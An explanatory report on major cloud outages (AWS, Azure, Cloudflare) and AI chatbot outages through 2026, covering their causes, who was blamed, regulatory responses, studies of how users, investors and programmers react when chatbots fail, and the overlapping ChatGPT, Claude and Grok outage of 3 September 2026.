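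The failure disrupted websites at Heathrow and NatWest and key systems at Alaska Airlines. The Scottish Parliament suspended business because members could not vote electronically, and postponed a debate on land reform. MyJoyOnline reported that NatWest's customers could still use its mobile app, web chat and telephone service, and that Microsoft posted updates on X after some users could not open its status page.

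### Cloudflare suspects an attack

Cloudflare's network began to fail shortly before 11.30 UTC on 18 November, and the company published a full explanation that evening (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare constantly updates a file that helps it distinguish human visitors from automated ones. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which doubled its size and pushed it past a fixed limit, so the software that read it crashed. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the fault spread to every machine through a small security file that had to be sent out quickly.

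The engineers at first suspected an attack, for two reasons. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes, and for a while some versions were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down. Because the company hosted the page elsewhere, with no connection to its own network, some engineers concluded that somebody must be attacking both. In their chat room, they worried about a recent series of very large attacks that flooded networks with traffic.

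The team took more than two hours after the first errors to become confident that the file was responsible. The suspicion of an attack may account for some of that time, but engineers also spent much of it trying to repair a storage service that was failing only as a result of the original fault. They restored most traffic by 14.30 and everything by 17.06.

Outsiders also suspected an attack, with less information. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare outage hints at nefarious "traffic spike" as service impact spreads* treated the company's remark about unusual traffic as a sign of foul play. In its later report, Cloudflare ruled out an attack and admitted that its own staff had wrongly suspected one. The admission, which Cloudflare could easily have left out, made its denial more believable.

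The Cloudflare outage cut off ChatGPT, Claude, X and New Jersey's public transport website, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Anyone who switched from one chatbot to the other could have seen the same error, because both relied on Cloudflare. Many people who went to Downdetector to find out what was happening saw the error there too.

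### Blaming the app or the cloud

When an app fails, its users usually see only the app's name. Halifax told customers on its website that "we're currently having some technical problems", but did not mention AWS. Downdetector had 6,925 reports against Lloyds at 9.31 that morning, according to The Independent's *MPs question why key parts of IT infrastructure is hosted abroad*. The customers who sent them had little reason to suspect AWS. Meredith Whittaker, who runs Signal, found that many of its users were surprised to learn that it used AWS.

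During the Cloudflare outage, visitors to several sites saw the message "Please unblock challenges.cloudflare.com to proceed", which made it seem that their own browsers were at fault.

Once the news had named AWS, people shifted the blame to it, and thousands still blamed it wrongly when Azure failed nine days later. Some businesses encouraged people to blame cloud companies. Alaska Airlines attributed its trouble to "a global outage impacting the Microsoft Azure platform" within hours. The statement was true and more useful to passengers than Halifax's message, but it left out the airline's decision to rely on Azure without an adequate substitute.

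Cloud companies point to that decision by the customer, which the public can easily miss. When a reporter asked AWS why a fault in Virginia had disrupted HMRC, the company referred the reporter to HMRC, according to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*. AWS holds that customers share responsibility for the resilience of what they build. Brent Ellis of the research firm Forrester partly agreed, saying that HMRC and Lloyds must have had some dependency on Virginia and that this was "an architecture choice" and not necessarily AWS's fault. But he added that the dependency could have come from a supplier's software, where the customer might not have been able to see it. Customers can fairly be blamed for a dependency they chose, but much less for one that only AWS could have told them about. For instance, a defect made one of AWS's own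 database products contact Virginia from every region.

Postman, more candidly than most, blamed AWS for the original failure and itself for letting its status page and internal coordination depend on AWS.

### What customers could recover

Cloud contracts typically compensate customers with credit towards future bills, which can be tiny compared with a day's lost sales. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but smaller ones mostly cannot, as the lawyer Melissa Ventrone said in Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025), where she called AWS "the gorilla in the room".

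Insurance covers only part of the losses from such an outage. Policies against computer failure generally covered this kind of event, but most impose a waiting period before they pay for interrupted business, and many customers were back online within hours. The analytics firm CyberCube's preliminary estimate put losses at $38 million to $581 million, and the firm expected only a moderate effect on insurers. Nine days after the outage, the British government said it did not yet know the cost.

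In the House of Lords, one peer said that Amazon's share price had not moved, and asked whether the government and consumers were therefore paying for the outage. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that businesses should take responsibility for their own protection, install security updates and get a cybersecurity certificate. None of these measures would have helped them on 20 October, because the outage was not caused by an attack.

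Westminster Brief reproduces the debate, much of which showed the same confusion. Peers asked whether a hostile state had caused the outage and whether that would be an act of war, though AWS had already blamed DNS and Lord Leong had said there was no evidence of malice. Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall more usefully asked whether people still had the basic skills to go back to pen and paper if a failure lasted, and Lord Leong referred her to the guidance on a government website.

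### Letters to the Treasury and the trade commission

While AWS was still recovering, Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, wrote to Lucy Rigby, the minister responsible for financial services. Since January 2025 the Treasury had been able to put critical third parties under financial regulators' supervision. Hillier asked why it had not done so with AWS or any other large technology company, whether it was worried that "seemingly key parts of our IT infrastructure are hosted abroad", and what it was doing about HMRC.

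The committee questioned Rigby on 4 November. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Bobby Dean pointed out that AWS and Google had told the committee on 9 October, before the outage, that they expected to be designated. A Treasury official said the department had to wait for a recommendation from the regulators. Hillier replied that the law did not prevent the department from starting the process itself, and the official agreed to check. Another official noted that the rules cover only services to financial firms, so they would not have applied to HMRC, the example that had most alarmed MPs.

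Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and other advocacy groups wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. They described a "precarious overreliance" on a few cloud companies and asked the commission to review whether those companies' market power was making whole industries fragile. CyberScoop, which reported the letter, received no comment from the commission.

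The letter combines two separate claims. The outage was good evidence that many organisations depend on AWS, but not that AWS had suppressed competition or that a more competitive market would have avoided the fault. With ten cloud companies of equal size, each failure would affect fewer organisations at once, but a bank whose own supplier failed would be no better off.

### Sovereign clouds

Others wanted nationally controlled cloud services, often called sovereign clouds. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British provider Civo, asked why HMRC and large banks depended on a data centre on America's east coast. The question is reasonable, though his company sells an alternative. Owen Sayers, a security architect with long experience in the public sector, argued that nationally important services should be under national control.

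Separation from Virginia would have helped on 20 October, and there is some evidence for this, because AWS's isolated cloud for the US government kept working. A cloud's nationality does not protect it from a race condition. Dario Maisto, also of Forrester, argued that customers can be sure of avoiding foreign dependencies only if their region is physically and logically isolated, so that they cannot create one even by accident. AWS was then preparing to open such a region in Germany. A European customer could thus get the technical protection from an American company, and the remaining argument for domestic ownership is political, about who has control in a dispute.

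A contractor told CyberScoop that civilian agencies often prefer AWS's ordinary cloud to its isolated government cloud because the government one costs more, has fewer features and gets some updates months late.

### The case for the large clouds

Defenders of the cloud companies compared them with the in-house data centres they had replaced. An adviser to several of the companies told CyberScoop that a firm with its own data centre can shut it for maintenance early on a Sunday, while AWS can never shut down. Nicholas Weaver, a network security researcher, wrote that six hours of failure every two years or more, which he put at 99.99 per cent availability, was "damn near" perfect.

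Weaver's arithmetic overstates reliability. Six hours of downtime in two years is about 99.97 per cent uptime, while 99.99 per cent would allow one six-hour failure in nearly seven years. The Virginia region also had serious failures in February 2017, when an employee mistyped a command, and in December 2021. Even so, few businesses could match its reliability with their own machines.

This defence concerns only the average customer, so it leaves out the effect of simultaneous failures. If a thousand organisations each lose ten hours a year, the total is the same whether they fail on different days or all at once, but when they all fail at once, their customers cannot turn to one that is still working.

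### Whether to use several clouds

Many of the experts who commented that day recommended spreading services over several regions or companies. The benefit depends on whether a service can keep running when one of them fails. If two clouds fail independently and each is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, or almost nine hours a year, a service that can switch instantly between them should be down for only about 30 seconds a year. A service that needs both would be down for more than 17 hours. The Azure failure did stop some services that used both Azure and AWS.

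Switching to a back-up is rarely instant. According to BTW Media, a second region is merely "inventory" if a customer has to start servers, change permissions or redirect traffic during the emergency, because those functions may have failed. The reliable method is to pay to keep enough servers running in the second region all the time. Aimee Cardwell, a former security chief at UnitedHealth, told Bloomberg that switching to a back-up would be necessary in an outage of more than 12 hours, but doubted that it was worth the money for a four-hour outage. She said some companies had protected only their most important functions and "weren't screaming".

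Back-up systems can also cause failures. At AWS, health checks meant to route traffic around broken equipment took working equipment out of service. Running a service on two companies' clouds adds more such systems, and staff must learn two sets of tools and keep data synchronized. Whittaker doubted that Signal had much choice, since few companies can support a worldwide messaging service.

Improvised switching has its own risks. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations to ask, including who had approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unauthorised services, and whether "just for now" arrangements had become permanent.

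For most businesses, then, a full duplicate of their systems on a second cloud is probably poor value. The case for one is much stronger in payments, emergency services and tax systems, where an outage harms people who did not choose the supplier.

### What had changed by late 2026

AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide and promised to fix it before turning it back on. It also promised to limit how much equipment its health checks can remove and to test the recovery process that had jammed. BTW Media found no independent audit of whether these repairs work.

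Microsoft blocked changes to customers' settings for a week after its outage. It then slowed the worldwide rollout of these changes from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes, which gives faults more time to appear but makes customers wait longer. It has also added a process called the "Food Taster" to each server. This process loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic, so bad settings crash only that process.

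The European Union named 19 technology providers as critical to its financial industry on 18 November 2025, the day Cloudflare failed. Britain placed AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under supervision from 13 July 2026. The British scheme does not cover Cloudflare or HMRC's use of AWS.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, and Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two more on consecutive days in September 2026. On 29 September, a badly timed software release in Sweden disrupted access to OpenAI's models through Azure for about six hours. Health checks prolonged the disruption by repeatedly restarting servers, much as they had worsened the AWS outage. The next evening, a surge of postponed updates disrupted networking services in more than 30 regions. Microsoft wrote that customers could not have avoided or reduced the effects of the second outage.

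## What users do when a single chatbot stops working

When one chatbot fails, its users lose far less than people did in the Iberian blackout, and rival chatbots usually keep working. But many people now use a chatbot every day for all sorts of small tasks, and some treat one as a friend, so reactions range from jokes to grief.

### ChatGPT's outages in 2024 and 2025

On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT stopped accepting messages at 7.33 am Pacific time and recovered at 10.17 am. Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also failed that morning, but more briefly. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* raised the possibility of a larger fault behind all three, but a rush of ChatGPT users to the other two could have produced the same pattern.

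All of OpenAI's services failed on 11 December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers had released a new monitoring service to all the company's clusters, the large groups of servers that run its products. The service made every server send demanding requests to the system that manages its cluster, which overloaded that system in the largest clusters. The engineers had tested the change on a cluster too small to show the problem. Servers also kept copies of one another's addresses for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the release continued.

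Engineers identified the cause at 3.16 pm Pacific time, just as customers began to notice trouble, but they could not remove the new service without the overloaded management system. The first cluster recovered at 4.36 pm and the last at 7.38 pm. OpenAI apologised to all its customers and conceded that it had "fallen short" of its own expectations.

OpenAI said that neither a recent launch nor a security incident caused the outage. But many users had already settled on a reasonable but wrong explanation, and blamed ChatGPT's new link to Apple's iPhone software, as *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade* (2024) reported. Windows Central's *A compilation of hilarious memes about ChatGPT's global outage from yesterday* (2024) reproduced an estimate of the extra load, which assumed that 40 per cent of eligible iPhones had installed the update.

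Two weeks later, on 26 December, ChatGPT failed again at 10.40 am and did not fully recover until 6.20 pm. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Blames Cloud Provider For ChatGPT Outage* reported that a data centre failure at OpenAI's cloud supplier had affected OpenAI's databases. The headline omits that OpenAI also attributed the length of the outage to its own failure to set up an automatic way to switch to another site.

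The ChatGPT outage of 10 June 2025 began at about 8 am in Britain, as people were starting work, and affected both free and paying users. *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* (Manraj, 2025) gives its length as 10 hours in one place and 34 in another, perhaps because some functions recovered much later than others. People searched Google more than 500,000 times for the status of OpenAI's services. One user wrote on X, "Suddenly ChatGPT goes down and I no longer know how to work."

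Dev Nag, who runs a company that sells AI software to businesses, told Manraj that most of those searches came from workers using ChatGPT without their employers' knowledge. He also said that many users permanently adopted a second chatbot that day. Both claims are plausible, but search totals cannot show who was searching or what they did afterwards, and Nag's company stands to benefit from the claims because it sells approved alternatives. A second chatbot is only a partial safeguard, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*).

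Manraj also points out a security risk. Employees who can't ask their IT department for help with a forbidden tool will look for a solution themselves, and they would be unusually receptive to a fraudulent message offering access to ChatGPT.

### Jokes and distress

Most of the posts that news sites quote from these outages are jokes. During a failure in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted a woman who told her husband that ChatGPT made her four times as fast, so "if ChatGPT goes on break, I go on break". International Business Times UK's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that when the service failed on 3 February 2026, people posted memes asking whether they were now supposed to use their brains.

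Users also wanted to know whether others were affected. One asked on X that day, "Is it down or it's just for me?" Another joked that the only correct response to any outage was to search X for other people with the same problem.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) studied such talk more systematically, applying netnography, an adaptation of ethnography to online communities, to Reddit discussions of the December 2024 outage. It found frustration, humour, anxiety and attempts to cope, and argued that dependence on AI has three overlapping parts: emotional attachment, reliance on the tool to get things done, and habits of thought adapted to having it.

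Those categories are useful because the same joke about being unable to work could come from someone mildly inconvenienced or from someone who has forgotten how to do a task. But a netnography, like any sample of posts, can't establish how common each reaction is. The jokes in the press also don't show that joking was more common than distress among users, because journalists select posts that will amuse readers and a frightened person may not post at all.

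Other evidence suggests that some users would find an outage frightening. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations with a chatbot, described people who asked it about almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Their conversations ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and they were acutely distressed at the prospect of reaching a message limit or losing a conversation. These were severe cases, not typical users, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a very small proportion would be a large number.

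### Four days at work without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* reports a study of heavy chatbot users in South Korea, ten of whom completed four working days without chatbots. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

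Participants often put tasks off or lowered their standards. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Several underestimated how long their work would take, and one, a teacher, sometimes had to work overtime. People used to getting an answer in one go found ordinary web searches laborious.

Participants were also reluctant to ask other people. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for a man who bothers others with questions he could look up himself. Another normally sought a second opinion by switching from ChatGPT to Grok. But some who did ask colleagues or friends found their help better than a chatbot's.

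Participants also understood their work more clearly during the break and felt that it belonged to them. But the developer admitted to being unable to "even catch a bug", and one student, who had never completed a coding assignment without ChatGPT, would not have joined the study if one had been due that week.

A real outage would probably be harder in some ways, because it gives no warning. The participants knew the dates in advance and could avoid deadlines. But most outages end within hours and leave rival chatbots available, which would probably make them easier than the study, where the researchers asked participants to give up all chatbots. The study also provides little evidence about occasional users, because it recruited people who were already dependent on chatbots.

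### Share trading during outages

Economists have used ChatGPT's outages as natural experiments because they are not timed around the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and searched the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

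Trading began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade frequently.

Two accounts from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6 per cent.

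*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a study of private investors during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, found a result closer to the smaller figure. The study compared trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent. The result held when the study excluded short outages and days with important economic news, and a placebo test found no effect.

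Both studies also found that prices became less volatile during outages. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the absence of well-informed traders, and conclude that ChatGPT helps share prices reflect companies' real prospects in the long run. The other study suggests that ChatGPT leads private investors to similar opinions, so that they overreact together. It found that during outages their opinions on individual shares diverged more, and prices of different shares moved together less.

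Both explanations could be right, since Cheng and colleagues emphasize institutions and He studied private investors. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also found signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. But its model suggests that wider use could eventually make markets less efficient by causing more traders to make the same mistakes. None of these studies had data on what investors typed into ChatGPT, so the reason for the change in trading remains an inference.

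The estimated effects may be too low if some investors switched to other chatbots. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's failure shutting down the market were "unwarranted" because rivals were available. This is reasonable for a single-service outage, but it assumes that the rivals can handle the extra demand.

### Italian programmers during the 2023 ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began at the end of March 2023 and lasted about four weeks, cut people off for much longer than an outage. The best-known result, that programmers' output halved, comes from a first version of the research, since replaced. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day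 fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 per cent.

That is a fall of about half, but releases are rare and are only one measure of output. The same programmers' total activity did not fall, and releases returned to normal after two working days. According to the paper, the brief drop was probably due to the time programmers spent finding ways around the ban.

The replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on output. But Italian users closed fewer issues, which are the reported bugs and requests that programmers work through. Their daily chance of closing one fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 per cent.

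Less experienced users, defined as those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. The increase then shrank. One explanation is that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong in 2023, and these users lost time on mistakes that an experienced programmer would notice. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

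Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type, because the ban did not cover it. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that Copilot mainly completed code, while ChatGPT could also discuss a project's design and help find bugs, so Copilot was only a partial replacement.

The ban seems to have had a clearer effect on financial analysts. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

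These results are a weak guide to an outage in late 2026. In 2023, programmers typically asked a chatbot questions and copied the answers, and they could carry on without it. Many programmers now give whole tasks to AI agents, which write and test code with little supervision. An outage can interrupt such a task halfway, and the programmer may have to finish code they did not write. Newer models also give fewer of the faulty answers that made the ban partly helpful to beginners.

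### People who lose an AI companion

An ordinary outage can badly upset people who use chatbots as friends or partners. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of mainly teenage users of companion chatbots, one user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Outages did not distress everyone in the study.

Most research concerns companies that permanently close or alter a companion chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such changes on 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, users lost a service, character or model altogether. Others removed a feature or restricted conversations. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 cases and offered practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, in only 8.

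Do and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of individual cases. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users. Most described a complex emotional loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Replika users mourned in 2023 when the company removed erotic role-play, even though they could still talk to the same companion. When the maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, ran out of money, families had to deal with both a broken product and an upset child.

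Users of general-purpose chatbots can react the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew its predecessor, GPT-4o, many users protested that they had lost a friend. ChatGPT itself was working normally, so a status page would not have shown an outage.

Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of the changes, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language of each post and compared the forums with unrelated ones to account for wider trends. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent on average. The odds rose by about 6 per cent for stress and 11 per cent for suicidal language, although the data were also consistent with no increase in suicidal language.

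When a company removed something that users relied on to maintain their relationship with the chatbot, the odds of suicidal language afterwards were about 46 per cent higher than after changes that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose much more when companies offered no practical help than when they did. Some of these effects faded over the following two weeks.

The study's evidence on warning users is less clear. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which notice reduced feelings of loss, especially among people with strong attachments. In their own data, poor communication had no detectable effect at first, but signs of depression grew over the following days. Soulmate's users had about a week's notice but no practical help, and a warning may be of limited use to people who cannot act on it.

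These figures come from forum posts rather than from patients, and people who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than most users. The researchers also generally included a change only if it had provoked complaints or removed access completely. Software can mistake grief for suicidal feeling when someone writes that a companion has died. The findings are still a good reason to treat companion services differently from other chatbots, because a rival service can replace a tool for writing emails but not a particular companion.

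### Whether chatbots are becoming more reliable

Ookla, which owns Downdetector, analysed US outage reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four AI services had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The reports count complaints rather than affected people.

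| Service | High-report days, first quarter of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39 | Almost no reports in early 2025, then a steady level from mid-July; March 2026 had nearly three times as many as February |
| Gemini | 7 | None in the first quarter of 2025 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 3 | Far fewer reports at weekends |
| ChatGPT | 2 | Typical daily reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later |

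Claude's total exaggerates the difference. A service that starts with very few users has a low median number of complaints, so once it becomes popular, even a modest fault can bring in ten times that number. But growth does not explain everything. Ookla found that Claude's problems clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, while people were rapidly adopting its agents for programming and office work.

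ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because its typical number of complaints fell while its audience grew to more than 900 million people a week. Its bad days still drew the most complaints of the four. NoCode.tech lists 67,567 on 2 December 2025 and 55,039 on 4 February 2026, while the AWS failure of October 2025 produced about 315,000.

Providers' status pages give users limited help in judging reliability. On 3 February 2026, when Downdetector received more than 13,000 reports in an hour, OpenAI described the problem on its status page as "elevated error rates", which gave little indication that many people could not use the service at all. OpenAI later reported there that it had identified the issue and "applied necessary mitigations", but did not say what the issue was. Some users found recent conversations missing when they returned.

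OpenAI also warns on its page that its availability figures combine all subscription levels, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. A paying customer whose preferred model has failed can therefore see a high availability figure that is accurate for OpenAI's users as a whole.

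## Three AI providers down at once on 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time on Thursday 3 September 2026, as the American working day began. Switching to another chatbot, the obvious fallback when one fails, therefore did not work for many people. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI (still called xAI in many reports), the AI business of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Nobody has established that the three outages had a single cause, though Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason.

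### How the morning unfolded

The times below come mostly from the companies' status pages and statements. They are in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York and seven ahead of San Francisco.

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37 to 12:56 | One Claude model, Sonnet 5, has a short outage |
| About 13:23 | Several larger Claude models begin to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, on phones and in other companies' software |
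| 13:41 | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 14:43 | A routing error at OpenAI cuts off some users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
| 14:58 | OpenAI announces that it is investigating |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Anthropic reports that only two Claude models are still failing |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
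| 17:07 | Grok is working again |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* called Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although its own figures show Claude's errors starting seven minutes earlier. Such a small gap is weak evidence of which service failed first, because the recorded times depend on how quickly each company noticed the problem.

Ticong compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. The overlap could have been as short as 34 minutes, since OpenAI said it had fixed the routing error at 15:17. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors, so many users probably had trouble for longer.

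ChatGPT outage reports on Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States, compared with roughly 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Pulsetic, another monitoring service, had the opposite ranking. Its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows a peak of 185 reports an hour for Claude, while its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows only 11 an hour for OpenAI. These counts evidently depend on who visits each tracker as well as on how bad the outage is.

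Google's Gemini kept working. About 500 people complained about it on Downdetector, but Google never reported an outage, as Schoon noted that morning in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026). Some of the complaints may have come from people who blamed the wrong service, or from new users who found Gemini slow. Claude was never completely down, because Sonnet was working again by the time the larger models failed.

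### Claude's computers in Memphis

That afternoon SpaceXAI attributed Grok's failure to "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to "our impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis. Musk promised "corrective action", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

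Anthropic agreed in May to rent capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's giant data centres in the Memphis area. SpaceX disclosed the agreement in the filing it made before selling shares to the public, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower initial rate, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

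SpaceX rents computers to a direct rival partly because it had trouble using them itself. It had planned to train its best models on three sites at once, but the connections between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than ten miles away, were too slow. Ludlow (2026) reported this in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, citing people familiar with the matter, who also mentioned ageing network equipment. Renting has since become the larger part of SpaceX's AI business, bringing in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

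There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI used the site. ZURB, a design company that writes about the technology industry, listed SpaceX's computing customers as Google, Anthropic, Reflection AI and Cursor. A fault in Memphis could explain why Grok and Claude failed together, but it would not directly explain ChatGPT's failure.

There is a fairly good case that Memphis caused Claude's trouble. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue". Claude's partial failure also fits, because ITPro pointed out that Anthropic has several other computing suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Losing only one supplier could stop some models while others kept running.

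But a rental contract does not show which Claude models were running in Memphis that morning. Google was also a customer, and Gemini stayed up. If Anthropic had taken the whole of Colossus 1, as Ludlow reported, Grok was presumably running elsewhere, and a single fault would have had to hit a site that both companies used, such as Colossus II, or equipment that served several sites. Sonnet's short outage, almost an hour before Grok failed, could also mean that Anthropic had a separate problem.

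### Whether Claude's users overloaded ChatGPT

Some people on X suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two, but the theory doesn't explain why Claude and Grok failed at almost the same time.

Surges in demand have brought down chatbots before. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* described an earlier outage at Anthropic after many people had cancelled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US military. That surge built up over several days, so a closer parallel is the failure of Claude and Perplexity during a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, which Tech Newsday reported. But ChatGPT has far more users than its rivals, so its users could overwhelm a smaller service much more easily than Claude's and Grok's users could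 overwhelm ChatGPT.

OpenAI also gave a different explanation, with its spokesperson telling WIRED that a "routing error" had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. In principle, a routing error and a rush of users could combine. OpenAI (2026) attributed a 40-minute outage on 14 July to a settings change that sent too much traffic to too few servers, and extra users would make that kind of overload worse.

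The errors users reported on 3 September look more like misdirected traffic than overload. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collected their accounts. Some got a bare "404" error, which normally means a server cannot find the page. One person could use ChatGPT with one paid account but not with another on the same computer, and the site loaded normally when nobody was logged in. An overloaded service would more often respond slowly or time out, as ChatGPT did in July.

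### How likely a coincidence was

Outages at these companies are common, which makes it more plausible that three large services failed on one morning by chance. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July 2026 and 19 for August, or almost one a day. The Claude outage on 3 September lasted 170 minutes. If OpenAI's incidents began at random times, the chance of at least one beginning during a Claude outage of that length would be about 10 per cent.

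That figure is too high for a failure as large as this one, because many of the listed incidents were presumably minor. Still, Claude's website was unavailable for about 13 hours in the 90 days up to 4 September, which left plenty of opportunities for an overlap. Outages are also more likely to coincide than if their timing were random, because engineers at all these companies change their systems during American working hours, when demand is high.

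Routing errors in particular can happen without an outside cause. OpenAI had one in July, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes an outage on 14 December 2025 to another routing error.

Most plausibly, a fault in Memphis stopped Grok and quite possibly some of Claude's models, and OpenAI then made an unrelated mistake. If so, the Claude and Grok outages were correlated, and ChatGPT's happened at the same time by coincidence. A rush of users may have made OpenAI's problem worse, but there is no direct evidence of this.

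### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic could largely settle the question about Claude by naming the cause. Its status page updates, copied by Pulsetic, show that engineers had identified the cause by 13:41, but not what it was. Engadget found that Anthropic had not said whether the problem was related to SpaceXAI's data centre.

Anthropic has been more open about other failures. In December 2025 it published the cause about an hour after service returned. On 28 August 2026, six days before the triple outage, it blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a fault in two of its products. It may have been reluctant to criticise a cloud provider that is also a competitor. But "infrastructure issue" would describe a fault in its own systems equally well, so its silence is poor evidence for either explanation.

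OpenAI (2026) attributed an earlier outage, on 23 July, to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. When WIRED asked about 3 September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed the outages to an outside cause.

OpenAI has since marked its page for the September incident "Write-up published", but a report from OpenAI can explain at most why ChatGPT failed. Only Anthropic and SpaceXAI can confirm whether Claude went down because of Memphis.

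### Claims of a common cause

Notebookcheck found that much of the coverage blamed the outages, without confirmation, on a failure in the East US region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, on which all three services supposedly relied. Microsoft's status history had no entry for that region on 3 September. Its most recent report was from 23 July, the day of an OpenAI outage that OpenAI blamed on a supplier. If that supplier was Microsoft, a serious Azure failure showed up in both companies' reports in July, but none did in September.

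The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents and uses AI to write some of the entries. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) still repeats the possible link to Azure, though it describes the link as unconfirmed. It also dates the outage to 3 June 2024, more than two years too early. Researchers who use the database to count such incidents could easily record an outage in 2024 that never happened.

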